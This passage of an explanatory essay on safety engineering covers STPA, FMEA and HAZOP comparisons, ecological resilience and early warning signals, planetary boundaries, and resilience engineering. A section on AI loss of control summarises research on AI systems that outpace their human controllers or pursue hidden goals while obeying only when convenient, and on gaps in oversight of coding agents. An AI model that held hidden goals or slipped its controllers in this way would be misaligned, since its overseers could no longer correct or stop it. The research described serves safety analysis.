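The forecast supplier, left out in step three, reappears in the first scenario, as the handbook predicts. The second scenario matters more for deciding what to do, because it means even a perfect forecast would not protect the river. To cover sabotage, the analyst also asks whether somebody could cause each scenario on purpose, for instance by falsifying the forecast.

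Several constraints follow. The authority must know the flow below the last farm within hours. An order to cut must reach the pumps without waiting for a farmer to read a message. The schedulers must not all start at once. And the permits must depend on the river. If the river brings *Q* cubic metres a second, each of the hundred farms can have

(*Q* − 5) / 100.

That is 0.15 when the river brings 20, and 0.09 when it brings 14. A fixed permit of 0.15 would be safe at 20, but at 14 it would let the farms pump the river dry.

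A second forecast supplier would help less. If half the farms had used a second supplier whose forecast was right that week, the total draw would have been 14, leaving 6 in the river. But in a week that really was hot, both suppliers' forecasts would have led every farm to draw 0.16.

These remedies need analysing too. If a gauge controls the pumps automatically, a gauge stuck on a low reading could shut off the pumps for all hundred farms during a heatwave. The analyst has to return to step three with the new control action, and may decide that the valley needs a second gauge or a limit on how long an automatic cut can last.

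### What a failure analysis would have found

The usual alternative is to go through the system part by part, as in *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), which dates from the 1940s. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps. The analyst lists what each part has to do and how it could fail to do it, then gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10: how severe its effect would be, how likely it is, and how hard it would be to detect. Multiplying the scores gives a *risk priority number*, and the team deals first with the failures that have the highest numbers.

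In the valley, one entry would be a pump that sticks open at 0.18. It takes an extra 0.06 from a river that normally has 3 to spare above its minimum of 5, so an analyst might score it 2 for severity, 4 for likelihood and 3 for detection. The product is 24 out of a possible 1,000. Still looking at one farm, the analyst might also write that an overly dry forecast makes the scheduler use a third more water than usual. The farm stays within its permit, so this would also score low.

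A good FMEA team could do better by listing the forecast supplier as a part and tracing the effect of an error through all hundred farms. It would then find the invented week. It would be much less likely to find the hot week with a correct forecast, because nothing fails in that week. FMEA would work well for keeping the farmers' pumps and sensors running, and its scores give them an order for repairs, which STPA does not.

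### Does STPA find hazards that other methods miss?

An invented example can show how a method works, but its author knows the answer in advance. Leveson regards a 2022 fertiliser plant study by Jamal and colleagues as the most scientific comparison with HAZOP so far. HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, is standard in the chemical industry. A HAZOP team works through a design and asks what would follow from each deviation, such as "no flow" in a pipe.

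In Leveson's account, an experienced HAZOP team examined the plant's system for removing carbon dioxide before it went into operation. Independent reviewers checked the work, which produced 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because the team had not identified that a valve supplying seal gas needed to close whenever another unit, the methanator, shut itself down.

A second team applied STPA to the same system. Its members knew nothing about the fire and had only information from before the plant started up. They anticipated the causes of the fire and the plant's later corrections. The team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, took less than half the time, and knew the plant less well.

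Both teams found ordinary problems such as blocked or failed valves. Most of the problems the HAZOP team missed involved automation and the people working with it: missing logic in a controller, conflicting commands, or an automatic shutdown that works in all but one situation.

This is good evidence that a competent STPA team can find what a competent HAZOP team misses, but weaker evidence about how often that happens. The study used a plant where the HAZOP team had already missed the cause of a fire, so HAZOP could not have done better than STPA on that point. It might have done better at a plant where its actions had prevented a fire, but that plant would have had no incident to prompt a study. Leveson also gives no total for the STPA team's recommendations to compare with the 436, so a reader cannot tell how much work they would have created. A fairer trial would use both methods on many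 new plants and then compare the results with the incidents that occurred.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016) used 21 student participants to compare STPA with FMEA and with fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. STPA covered more of the software safety requirements, but analysts with little or no experience needed more time for it. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use and understand.

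Much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the method. Leveson and Thomas developed STPA, and Thomas appears to have co-written the fertiliser study, judging by the reference list in Leveson's 2026 paper. In their 2018 handbook, Leveson and Thomas wrote that in all the evaluations STPA had found everything the older methods found, plus many more scenarios, at much lower cost. Leveson is more careful in her 2026 paper, where she writes that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist, that the published ones have weaknesses, and that the process industry needs more, including on cost. She attributes part of the weakness to inexperienced STPA teams, which would bias results against her method.

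Ladkin (2014), an independent engineer, was also wary of generalising from a study that reworked an example from an aviation guideline using Leveson's approach. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a post to a safety engineering mailing list, he accepted that this was a standard way to compare methods and agreed that engineers have to do better than the traditional ones.

### From image generators to loss of control

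In an early comparison on AI, Rismani and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to text-to-image models, drawing on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who built or evaluated such models. For the stage at which engineers prepare the training data, each method produced 22 items. With both methods, they found that a filter for non-English text could also remove new English words or words that only certain social groups use. With STPA, they also found problems between groups of people. For example, the staff responsible for ethics might send filtering requirements too late for the engineers to use.

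The equal counts are probably a coincidence and mean little. The same lead analyst did both analyses, so ideas could carry over from one to the other. The analyst spent 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage, and nobody on the team had ten years' experience in safety engineering.

In a follow-up, *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA and wrote a guide called PHASE. They tried the method on a sepsis warning for premature babies, an automatic insulin system and an image generator for storyboards. PHASE widens the list of losses to include things like privacy and creativity. It also lets a component change its place in the control structure. For example, the sepsis warning advises doctors if they may ignore it, but in effect controls them if the hospital requires them to follow it. PHASE also adds a cause that older machines rarely had, which is that retraining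 or new uses can change what a system can do after its safeguards are in place. The third step, listing unsafe control actions, needed little change.

More recent work has turned to *loss of control*, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) studied the simplest case, where people control a process that contains an AI. They listed how properties of AI could break the control loop at each point. For example, an AI may work so much faster than its human controllers that a correct command arrives too late. Or it may have goals other than those the controllers assume, and follow instructions only when they do not conflict with those goals. In STPA's terms, the controllers' process model is then wrong. The team Compiled these factors into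 a table of prompts for analysts working on real systems. The table does not cover how to give an AI the right goals, and the team did not compare it with tables built on other methods.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined a generic AI company that uses a coding agent, an AI that writes and runs software, on its own code. They reconstructed the company from public documents and assumed that it already had monitoring, human review and restricted access. Using STPA, they found ways that harm could occur even with all these safeguards in place. In one, staff correctly decide to stop an agent, but the warning or the decision comes too late to prevent the harm. The invented basin authority has the same problem when it emails the farmers at night.

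Carlucci and colleagues combined STPA with two other methods. The first, a relative of STPA, is used to find gaps in the description of a planned system. They applied it to the safety frameworks that AI companies publish and found four kinds of control action, including pausing or restricting a deployment, with no named person or team to carry them out. The frameworks also named someone who could widen the use of a model but nobody who could narrow it. The companies may well have such people without saying so. The second method is used to study how ordinary variation in daily work adds up, and the results suggested that small, reasonable adjustments could weaken several safeguards at once. The researchers had no access to a company's operations and did not confirm that any of this happens in practice.

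### How much depends on the analyst

Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts with the same documents would draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They call this normal for qualitative methods, and argue that STPA at least leaves a record of each judgement for others to check. That is an advantage over an unstructured discussion, but a regulator who receives one company's STPA still cannot assume that a second team would have produced a similar analysis.

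Language models now write such analyses, which makes the variation easier to measure. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool in which a model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. An ordinary program then creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and the model has to fill each slot or explain why the combination does not apply. The team ran five models, all more than a year old by then, on a car's emergency braking, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. Depending on the model, the average number of unsafe control actions per system ranged from 45 to 183.

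A longer list may not be better, since it can contain repeats and trivial entries. But a fourfold difference means that the slots do not make the analysis complete. They guarantee only that the model covers all four types for every command it has listed. If it leaves a controller out of the structure, the table has no rows for that controller.

The team then used STPA on the tool itself. The hazards they found included invented safety standards and reports released with uncorrected errors. They wrote rules to prevent these hazards and tested 21 of the rules on 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour. The tool's average safety score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2.

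The team also could not reproduce an early result in which stricter rules seemed to make the tool identify more of the hazards in its own design. When they repeated the test with fixed settings, the tool covered six of eight hazard themes with no rules and three with the full set. Stronger models did better, and a pair of them covered all eight. Anyone who relies on a model's analysis would do well to run it more than once and have an engineer review the differences.

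Human analysts have the same problem with completeness. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe control action provably complete, but the claim covers only the ways a known command can go wrong. Nobody can prove that a team has listed every loss, controller and command. Barrett and colleagues say they know of no hazard analysis method, including STPA, that can guarantee to find everything. So an STPA with no open items is poor evidence that a system is safe, though the analysis does identify specific problems that somebody can fix.

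### Working without probabilities

STPA also gives no probabilities. A basin authority with a limited budget would want to know whether the river will fall below 5 every August or once in fifty years, and it cannot learn this from the four steps. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the findings by the losses they lead to, but this helps only when the losses differ, and most of the valley's scenarios lead to the same loss, the death of fish.

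Leveson and Thomas leave probabilities out because software and people do not fail at random, measurable rates. Shared causes are a further problem, as with the two pumps on one canal. The river falls below 5 if at least 76 farms draw 0.16 while the rest stay at 0.12. If each farm had its own forecast, and each forecast had an independent one-in-ten chance per day of an error that led the farm to draw 0.16, the chance of 76 errors on the same day would be practically zero. If all the farms shared one forecast with the same error rate, the chance would be one in ten. An analyst needs to have drawn the control structure to know whether the farms share a forecast, and so which calculation applies.

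For the river, this is an argument for doing both. Hydrologists have flow records and the supplier has a history of its errors, so once STPA has identified the scenarios, the authority can estimate how often each would occur. There is much less data on loss of control over AI. Carlucci and colleagues point out that there is no record of catastrophic cases from which to calculate a rate. They chose not to rank their findings because any figures based on public information would look more precise than they were. A company could produce better figures from its own data on incidents and on how quickly its staff respond to alerts.

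### When nobody is in charge

STPA fits most easily where somebody has the authority to enforce a constraint. Suppose the invented river crossed a border and had no basin authority. The control structure would be a hundred schedulers side by side, each under its own farmer, with no controller above the farmers. The handbook allows this arrangement, and an analyst could still complete every step. But no one would be responsible for enforcing the main constraint, that total draws must not exceed the inflow minus 5.

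The handbook's definition of control includes law, insurance, culture and self-interest, so the analyst could look for weaker controls. The farmers might agree on quotas among themselves, or the scheduler companies might build in a common limit. STPA can help specify what such an agreement would require, including who measures the river and how fast the pumps must respond. It has no tools for analysing whether the farmers would sign the agreement or keep to it in a dry year, which depends on their incentives. Barrett and colleagues leave systems without a single controller, and systems in which several AI agents interact, to future work.

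The river is a further difficulty because nobody designed it. The analyst took the figure of 5 cubic metres a second from ecologists and treated it as fixed. The four steps can't test whether that figure is right, and a river that has just had a bad summer may need more than 5 cubic metres a second in the next.

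## How do ecosystems absorb shocks, and when do they stop?

A river can lose some of its capacity to recover from dry summers while its fish remain as plentiful as before, so counting the fish would not reveal the loss.

Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, distinguished resilience from stability, two properties that ecologists had tended to conflate. He defined stability as how quickly a system returns to its usual state after a disturbance and how little it fluctuates. Ecologists now often call this engineering resilience, and call the size of disturbance that a system can absorb its ecological resilience.

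An ecosystem can be very resilient but not very stable. The spruce budworm, a caterpillar that eats conifers in eastern Canada, had six outbreaks between the early 1700s and Holling's time, and was extremely rare in between. An outbreak starts when a run of dry years coincides with a forest full of mature balsam fir. It ends when the caterpillars have killed so many trees that their own numbers collapse. Spruce and birch survive better, so each outbreak gives them room that fir would otherwise take, and young fir then grows back. Populations swing enormously, but the same species persist. Holling called the forest highly unstable and argued that this instability makes it so resilient.

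The yearly catch of trout in Lake Michigan stayed at around six million pounds from 1898 to 1940. It rose for four years and then collapsed, and by the 1950s the trout were nearly extinct there. The sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that had spread through the lakes after a canal was built, probably triggered the collapse, although lampreys were still very scarce at the time. Holling argued that decades of fishing had already used up the trout's resilience, and that some other disturbance would have caused the collapse if the lamprey had not.

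One lake is not enough to prove this, because nobody can observe how it would have changed over the same century without fishing. But Holling also cites thirty years of records on Canada's forest insects. Populations in harsh climates varied widely in size and could absorb extreme weather, while those in mild climates were steadier and coped worse with an unusual year.

Some populations don't recover when the pressure on them eases. Lake Erie's herring crashed in the early 1920s and stayed scarce even though fishing declined. On cattle ranges in the western United States, grazing and fire prevention let mesquite and other shrubs replace the grass. In a 17-year experiment there, removing the cattle did not restore the grass once the shrubs were taking most of the water. Such a change to another stable state that persists after its cause has gone is called a *regime shift*.

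### A pasture with two stable states

A short equation shows how a regime shift can happen. Let *x* be the amount of vegetation on a pasture, with time in years:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*/10) − *c* *x*²/(1 + *x*²)

The first term is growth. Sparse vegetation grows almost in proportion to its amount, and growth stops at 10, when the pasture is full. The second term is how much the animals eat. They eat close to their maximum, *c*, on a full pasture, because they cannot digest any faster, and far less on a nearly bare one, because there is little to find. A rancher who adds animals raises *c*. *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter et al., 2012) used this model with these values to generate data containing a known collapse.

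Vegetation holds steady where growth equals grazing. Setting the two terms equal and solving for *c* gives the grazing rate that would hold the vegetation at any level *x*:

*c* = (1 − *x*/10)(1 + *x*²)/*x*

As *x* increases from near zero, this *c* falls to about 1.79 at *x* = 1.1, climbs to about 2.60 at *x* = 4.8, and then falls again. Three levels of vegetation therefore balance the equation for any grazing rate between 1.79 and 2.60. The highest and lowest are stable, and the middle one is a threshold. Vegetation that starts above the threshold settles at the upper level, and vegetation that starts below it settles at the lower one.

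Suppose the rancher starts with *c* at 1.0 and adds animals slowly. The vegetation declines gradually, from 8.9 to 5.0, as *c* approaches 2.60. Just past that point the upper state disappears, and the vegetation falls from about 4.8 to 0.4, slowly at first. Selling the few animals added last would not restore it. At *c* = 2.5 the vegetation would stay at about 0.5, and at 2.0 it would reach only 0.7. It recovers only when *c* drops below 1.79, and then it grows back to 7.7.

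The vegetation declines slowly at first, so the rancher can still stop the decline just by cutting *c* back to 2.5, as long as more than 3.7 of vegetation is left.

A sudden shock can also tip the pasture before *c* gets to 2.60. The table shows how its margin shrinks.

| Grazing rate *c* | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetation in the upper state | 7.3 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Threshold | 2.0 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
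| Largest sudden loss it can recover from | 73% | 37% | 9% |
| Return rate per year | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Years for half of a small disturbance to fade | 1.5 | 3.6 | 18 |
| Correlation between successive yearly readings | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

Before a fire, a pasture at *c* = 2.0 would look only modestly different from one at *c* = 2.5, with vegetation of 7.3 against 5.8. A fire that destroyed half the vegetation would do no lasting damage to the first pasture, but it would push the second below the threshold, and the vegetation there would keep shrinking after the fire was out.

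### Slowing down before the collapse

The last three rows of the table follow from the slope of the equation near the upper state. Let *f*(*x*) be its right-hand side, *x*\* the steady level and *y* a small deviation from that level. Then d*y*/d*t* is approximately *f*′(*x*\*) *y*, where

*f*′(*x*) = 1 − *x*/5 − 2*cx*/(1 + *x*²)².

At *c* = 2.0, *x*\* is 7.32 and the slope is −0.47, so a deviation shrinks in proportion to e^(−0.47*t*). The slope is only −0.19 at *c* = 2.5 and zero at the tipping point, where nothing pulls a small deviation back. This weakening is called *critical slowing down*.

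Weather disturbs a pasture a little every year. If the vegetation recovers slowly, each year's reading resembles the last. For a return rate *λ*, the correlation between successive yearly readings is e^(−*λ*), which rises from 0.62 to 0.83 as *c* goes from 2.0 to 2.5. The deviations also accumulate, so if the random disturbances stay the same size, the variance is proportional to 1/*λ* and grows about two and a half times. An observer could therefore detect an approaching collapse from vegetation readings alone, without knowing the equation or the threshold.

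The observer would need many readings. With thirty yearly readings from an early period and thirty from a later one, chance would produce a rise this large about one time in six even if nothing about the pasture had changed.

The return rate measures what Holling called stability, but the rancher needs to know the resilience. Both fall together in this model, but they can also move in opposite directions. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) describes work on ecological models in which the range of survivable shocks shrinks while recovery gets faster. Someone watching for slower recovery in such a system would be wrongly reassured.

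### Testing the warnings on real lakes

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known field test, which took place in two neighbouring lakes in the United States. One lake was dominated by small fish that eat zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae. It also held 39 adult largemouth bass, which eat the small fish, and the team added 42 more in three batches during 2008 and 2009. The bass produced about 1,280 young in 2009, and the small fish declined. The other lake already had plenty of bass, so the team left it alone for comparison.

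Floating sensors measured chlorophyll, a sign of algae, every five minutes. In the summer of 2009 its variance rose well above that of the comparison lake, and the return rate came close to zero. By about mid-August 2010 the two lakes had similar levels of small fish, zooplankton and algae. The warnings appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

This is strong evidence that the signals can occur outside computer models. But they appeared after the change had begun, and the experiment did not test whether anyone could still have stopped it. The researchers also chose conditions that favoured detection. They changed the lake slowly, sampled it constantly and had a second lake under the same weather for comparison. Carpenter conceded in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* that such intensive monitoring may not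 be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

Ordinary monitoring data give much poorer results. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) examined long records from nine lakes, treating plant and animal plankton as separate cases. Only four of the 18 cases met the study's criteria for a tipping point like the one in the grazing model. Other lakes also changed abruptly, but apparently through different mechanisms. Most of the indicators predicted change no better than chance. Methods that combined several species did slightly better, and a machine learning model did poorly. The usable yearly records had a median length of 17 years, which provides far fewer readings than the pasture calculation requires.

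False alarms can come from the system itself as well as from short records. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identified classes of systems that always show the signals although they have no tipping point. The signals can also miss a real tipping point. If a single large shock pushes a healthy system over its threshold, or if conditions change faster than the system can follow, there may be no slowing down to detect. The signals also disagree with one another in most published studies, according to *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers*.

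Published studies probably overstate how well early warning signals work. *How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions*, a study of currency markets, surveyed papers from 2014 to 2017 on many kinds of system and found that most reported success. But looking backwards from a known collapse reveals little about how often the same signals appear when no collapse follows. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by including 242 time series with no transition alongside 44 that had one.

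Dakos and colleagues suggest a more modest use, which is to rank similar places, such as individual coral reefs, by how close each appears to be to its threshold. A manager with money to protect three reefs out of twenty could use even a noisy ranking. Cheaper monitoring may also help. In *Monitoring resilience in bursts*, Delecroix, van Nes and colleagues (2024) simulated the same grazing model and found that short, intense bursts of readings could often reveal a loss of resilience with an eighth of the data in a continuous record.

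### When control makes an ecosystem fragile

Holling and Meffe (1996) argued in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management* that preventing disturbances altogether, as a manager might prefer to do if warnings are unreliable, often backfires. Control may work at first, but it reduces the system's natural variation, which makes the system less resilient. Eventually, a disturbance that the system would once have absorbed does serious damage.

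Fire suppression is a standard example. A crew that puts out every small fire leaves the dead wood and undergrowth in place. When a fire escapes on a hot, windy day, it has more fuel over a wider area, and it can kill old trees that smaller fires would have spared. Suppression also makes the forest more uniform. Small fires would leave patches of different ages, and a recently burned patch can stop the next fire from spreading.

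Control can also hide the warning. If the rancher reseeds after every dry year, the vegetation quickly returns to its usual level, and the readings no longer show that its natural recovery is slowing. The pasture looks healthier than it is until the rancher runs out of seed.

Holling and Meffe traced the mistake to the assumption that a problem is well defined, fairly simple and linear, so that twice the effort brings twice the result. Control is sensible where that assumption holds. For ecosystems, they proposed a "Golden Rule" that managers should keep the critical types and ranges of natural variation. The rule is hard to apply because managers must still work out which variation is critical, and a town at the edge of a forest cannot simply accept every natural fire. Deliberately lighting small fires in safe weather is a compromise that restores some of the variation while letting people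 control the timing.

The argument also rests largely on cases of failure. Studying only collapsed fisheries and burnt forests does not show how many tightly managed fisheries and forests did well. Perrow made the same complaint about accident investigators.

Holling and Meffe went further and wrote that the solution could not come from more regulation, only from incentives and more flexible institutions. But the ozone layer is recovering because governments banned the chemicals that were destroying it, as Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026) points out. The ban reduced a pressure on the atmosphere without suppressing the atmosphere's own fluctuations. In the pasture model, this corresponds to lowering *c* instead of holding *x* steady. Whether a policy reduces a pressure or suppresses fluctuations seems a better distinction than whether it uses rules or incentives, because a subsidy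 for putting out fires would do the same harm as an order to put them out.

### Limits for the whole planet

In 2009 a group led by the Swedish environmental scientist Johan Rockström applied similar thinking to the whole Earth and proposed nine *planetary boundaries*, limits on human pressure intended to keep the planet in conditions like those since the last ice age. For carbon dioxide the boundary is 350 parts per million. The air held about 280 before industrialisation and now holds a record 426 (Thompson, 2026, *9 'boundaries' keep Earth livable. We've breached 7 of them*).

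The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), in Germany, publishes an annual assessment. According to PIK's *Planetary Health Check* (2026), released in September, people have crossed seven of the nine boundaries. Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, gives the level of risk for each of the seven:

| Status in 2026 | Boundaries |
|---|---|
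| High risk | Climate change, biosphere integrity (the health of living nature), flows of nitrogen and phosphorus, "novel entities" such as synthetic chemicals |
| Increasing risk | Land use, fresh water, ocean acidification |
| Not crossed | Ozone layer, aerosols (fine particles in the air) |

Six planetary boundaries had been crossed in 2023, and ocean acidification became the seventh in 2025. The count stayed at seven in 2026, but it doesn't reflect that year's deterioration, which left all seven measures at their worst recorded values. A global average can also hide local harm. For example, some regions have unsafe levels of aerosols although the world as a whole is within the limit (We Don't Have Time, *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken*, 2026).

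A planetary boundary differs from a tipping point. PIK's *Planetary Health Check 2025* lists parts of the Earth that may have their own tipping points, including the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets, major ocean currents and the Amazon rainforest. In its 2026 assessment, PIK reports that early warning signs of tipping are emerging in key systems. These signs are a reason for concern, but they cannot confirm or date a collapse, because similar signals have often proved unreliable in studies of lakes.

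The absence of warning signals would also prove little. Delecroix and colleagues analysed data from a detailed simulation of the Atlantic's overturning circulation, which carries warm water north. The simulation added fresh water until the circulation collapsed. Even with the complete record, they found only weak signals before the collapse.

Coral reefs are under more visible strain. We Don't Have Time reports, citing PIK, that between January 2023 and September 2025 about 84% of the world's reef area experienced enough heat to cause bleaching, in which corals lose the algae that feed them. This figure measures heat exposure, and bleached coral can recover if the water cools in time, so it does not show how much reef has shifted to the other stable state, in which seaweed takes over. PIK's scientists also ask whether climate models overestimate how much carbon dioxide forests and soils will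 keep absorbing. If the models do, the same emissions would warm the planet more than governments expect.

Critics object that nobody has demonstrated a global threshold for some planetary boundaries, such as those for land use and nitrogen. A cleared forest in one country and an over-fertilised lake in another may each be serious without adding up to a global tipping point. Even locally, thresholds may be rarer than the theory suggests. O'Brien and colleagues cite a global analysis of how ecosystems respond to stress that found no consistent tipping points.

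The reply is that each boundary marks the start of a zone of rising risk, not necessarily a threshold. Katherine Richardson, an Earth systems scientist at the University of Copenhagen, compares crossing a boundary to having high blood pressure, which does not guarantee a heart attack but makes one more likely. This answers the objection, but if there is no threshold, where to draw the line depends partly on how much risk people will accept, which science alone cannot settle. It also means that "seven of nine" is a count of raised risks rather than approaching collapses.

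Whether a threshold exists still matters for policy because it affects whether damage can be reversed after an overshoot. Thompson reports that the United Nations acknowledged in September 2026 that warming will exceed 1.5°C. If damage grows smoothly with temperature, cooling the planet back to 1.5°C would reverse much of it, but if an ice sheet behaves like the pasture, returning to the temperature at which it tipped would not restore it.

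### What carries over to societies and machines

Planners now apply the word "resilience" to hospitals, power grids and public health. Limn's *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research* traces its use as a goal for critical systems to Holling's 1973 article. Some of his ideas apply well outside ecology. A company or a grid, like a trout population, can recover quickly from small disturbances and still be close to collapse, so recovering well from minor faults is weak evidence that it would survive a major one.

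Dividing a system into parts can help ecosystems persist too. Holling describes an experiment with predatory mites and the mites they eat. When both could move freely through their enclosure, the swings in their numbers grew. When barriers divided the enclosure, both species persisted, because survivors in one part could recolonise another. Engineers have a similar reason to divide a network into sections, although a failed transformer has to be repaired or replaced.

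Holling's preference for persistence over constancy applies less well to engineered devices. He accepted that constancy is the right aim for a device with a specific task in predictable conditions. An aircraft's brakes, for example, should perform the same way on every landing. The case for tolerating variation becomes stronger as the system's boundary widens to include the airport and then the weather.

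The budworm forest persists through cycles in which millions of trees die and new ones grow. In a society, such deaths would be the loss that people are trying to prevent, even if the institutions survived. Unlike trout, people can also foresee a shock and change the rules before it arrives.

Measurement is also harder. We can calculate the pasture's threshold because we know its equation, but nobody has such an equation for a society. Researchers have looked for slowing down in currency prices and in the moods of people with depression. Delecroix and colleagues used the record of one patient who answered questions up to ten times a day for 239 days. Few patients will keep that up, and false alarms are likely here, as they are in ecology.

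Another objection is that a resilient system may be a bad one. Holling noted that insect pests are extremely hard to eradicate because they are resilient. The overgrazed pasture is resilient too. At *c* = 2.5, the rancher would have to raise the vegetation about eightfold, from 0.46 to above 3.7, before it would continue to recover unaided. A cartel or a corrupt government can be just as hard to dislodge. People therefore have to decide which state they want to keep before trying to make it more resilient, much as an STPA team has to name its losses first. The rancher, a botanist and a herder with no other land may want three different pastures, and the equation cannot be used to decide whose preference should prevail.

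## How do people and organisations cope with events nobody planned for?

Unlike a trout population, people can notice that a plan no longer fits and change it. *Resilience engineering* is the study of how people and organisations keep working when events go beyond their plans. It began in 2004 with a meeting of fourteen researchers in Söderköping, Sweden. Its two best-known theorists are David Woods, of Ohio State University, and Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist.

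"Resilience" is a confusing word because people use it for different properties. Woods (2015) separated four meanings, which a hospital can illustrate:

| Meaning | Example in a hospital |
|---|---|
| Rebound | After a power cut, the hospital clears its backlog of operations within a week |
| Robustness | Standby generators carry the load during the kind of power cut that engineers designed them for |
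| Graceful extensibility | After a train crash brings in more patients than the emergency department can hold, staff turn other rooms into treatment areas |
| Sustained adaptability | Over decades, the hospital keeps its ability to adjust as diseases, treatments and funding change |

Rebound is close to what Holling called stability, and robustness is close to ecological resilience. Woods is mainly interested in graceful extensibility, which he defines as the opposite of brittleness. A brittle system collapses suddenly when events push it past its limits.

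### How Apollo 13 got home

On 13 April 1970 an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, about 320,000 kilometres from Earth, and the main spacecraft began to lose power. The three astronauts moved into the lunar module, the small craft for landing on the Moon. Its designers had equipped it to support two men for two days, but it now had to support three for nearly four days.

According to NASA, the crew cut the module's power use to about a fifth and drank a fifth of their normal amount of water. The module also had too few canisters for removing carbon dioxide from the air. The main craft had spares, but they were square and the module's openings were round. Engineers in Houston worked out how to make an adapter from plastic bags, cardboard and tape, and the crew built it from spoken instructions. When the crew reached Earth, the module had about 20% of its power and 9% of its water left.

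After the explosion on Apollo 13, the crew and controllers improvised by using up supplies that NASA had loaded in the lunar module for a Moon landing. This saved the crew, but they had to abandon the landing. Apollo 8 had flown to the Moon without a lunar module, and the same explosion would probably have killed its crew. After a simulated power failure during training for Apollo 10, controllers had also worked out how to use the module as a lifeboat.

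Hollnagel's chapter *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* defines a resilient system as one that can adjust before, during or after a disturbance and so keep performing as required. He lists four abilities this requires, and Apollo 13 needed all of them. The crew *responded* by changing craft. Controllers *monitored* the supplies and *anticipated* that the water would run out hours before re-entry unless the crew rationed it early. They had *learned* from the simulation. Woods's *Resilience is a Verb* (2018) replaces "monitor" with "synchronize", because people in different roles can each respond well and still get in one another's way.

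### Borrowing capacity from the neighbours

Woods uses the term *saturation* for the point at which a unit can no longer keep up with demand. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016), he measures the risk of saturation by comparing a unit's remaining room for manoeuvre with what current and coming events will require.

Suppose an intensive care unit has 12 beds, 11 of them full, and expects three more patients tonight, leaving it two beds short. A general ward with four free beds could take the two most stable patients, but it would then have only two free beds and a heavier workload. Woods calls this *reciprocity*: one unit gives up scarce capacity now and trusts the other to do the same for it later. If managers judge each unit only on its own targets, the ward has a reason to refuse. Woods cites a hospital study in which units protected themselves from running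 out of capacity in ways that sometimes reduced other units' ability to adapt.

Units also have to ask for help early. A fire commander who waits until more crews are certainly needed has usually waited too long, so commanders try to keep a reserve. A neighbour's spare capacity helps only if the same event doesn't use it up. In an epidemic, every ward fills at once, so none has beds to spare.

Woods argues that making a system more efficient improves its average performance but also makes it more brittle, so a larger share of its failures are big ones. He thinks people keep collapses from being more frequent by constantly catching problems before they grow. Skilled people do this so smoothly that their managers may not notice, and may cut the staff time it depends on.

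### Work as planned and work as done

Resilience engineers closely study how the work people do differs from the work managers imagine. No procedure covers every situation, so staff have to work out the rest themselves. After a surprise, managers often conclude that somebody failed to follow the plan, and they enforce it more strictly. Woods objects that this discourages initiative, leads people to hide useful adaptations and makes them retreat into narrow roles. He also accepts that initiative without coordination leaves people working at cross purposes.

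Rasmussen thought these same departures from the plan were how work drifts towards danger. A nurse who skips a double check to reach another patient sooner could be coping well or drifting towards danger. A good outcome doesn't show which, since drift can produce good outcomes for years. It is more useful to ask whether the short cut uses up a safety margin that somebody else is relying on, and whether that person knows.

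Woods argues that organisations should study surprises that people handled well, without waiting for a disaster. Some internet companies go further and deliberately cause small failures in their own live systems. They then review what happened without blaming anyone, to build skills for the next failure, which will probably be different.

### The dispute over Safety-II

Hollnagel turned this interest in everyday work into a general programme. In a 2014 book he called existing practice "Safety-I", in which safety means the absence of things going wrong and people learn mainly from accidents. He proposed adding "Safety-II", in which safety means the ability to make things go right. If a task fails once in 10,000 attempts, investigators who study only the failure ignore 9,999 successes.

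Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, replied that Safety-I is a straw man. Hollnagel wrote that accident analysis and risk assessment imply a belief that designers can foresee everything that can go wrong. In 40 years of work, Leveson had never met an engineer who believed this, and she pointed out that anyone who did would have no reason to assess risk. She called Safety-II "a giant step backward" because it puts too much weight on operators' behaviour. She argued that engineers have to build flexibility into the whole system, which her own systems approach, labelled Safety-III, already aims to do.

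Leveson co-edited the first book on resilience engineering with Hollnagel and Woods, so she was not objecting to resilience as a goal. She also complained that Hollnagel spends 200 pages attacking current methods and then recommends keeping them alongside Safety-II. If she is right, their practical disagreement is about how much effort to shift from current methods to Safety-II. They may also disagree partly because they have different industries in mind. Leveson draws mostly on aerospace and defence, and says that much of Hollnagel's book describes workplace safety, which she considers a separate field.

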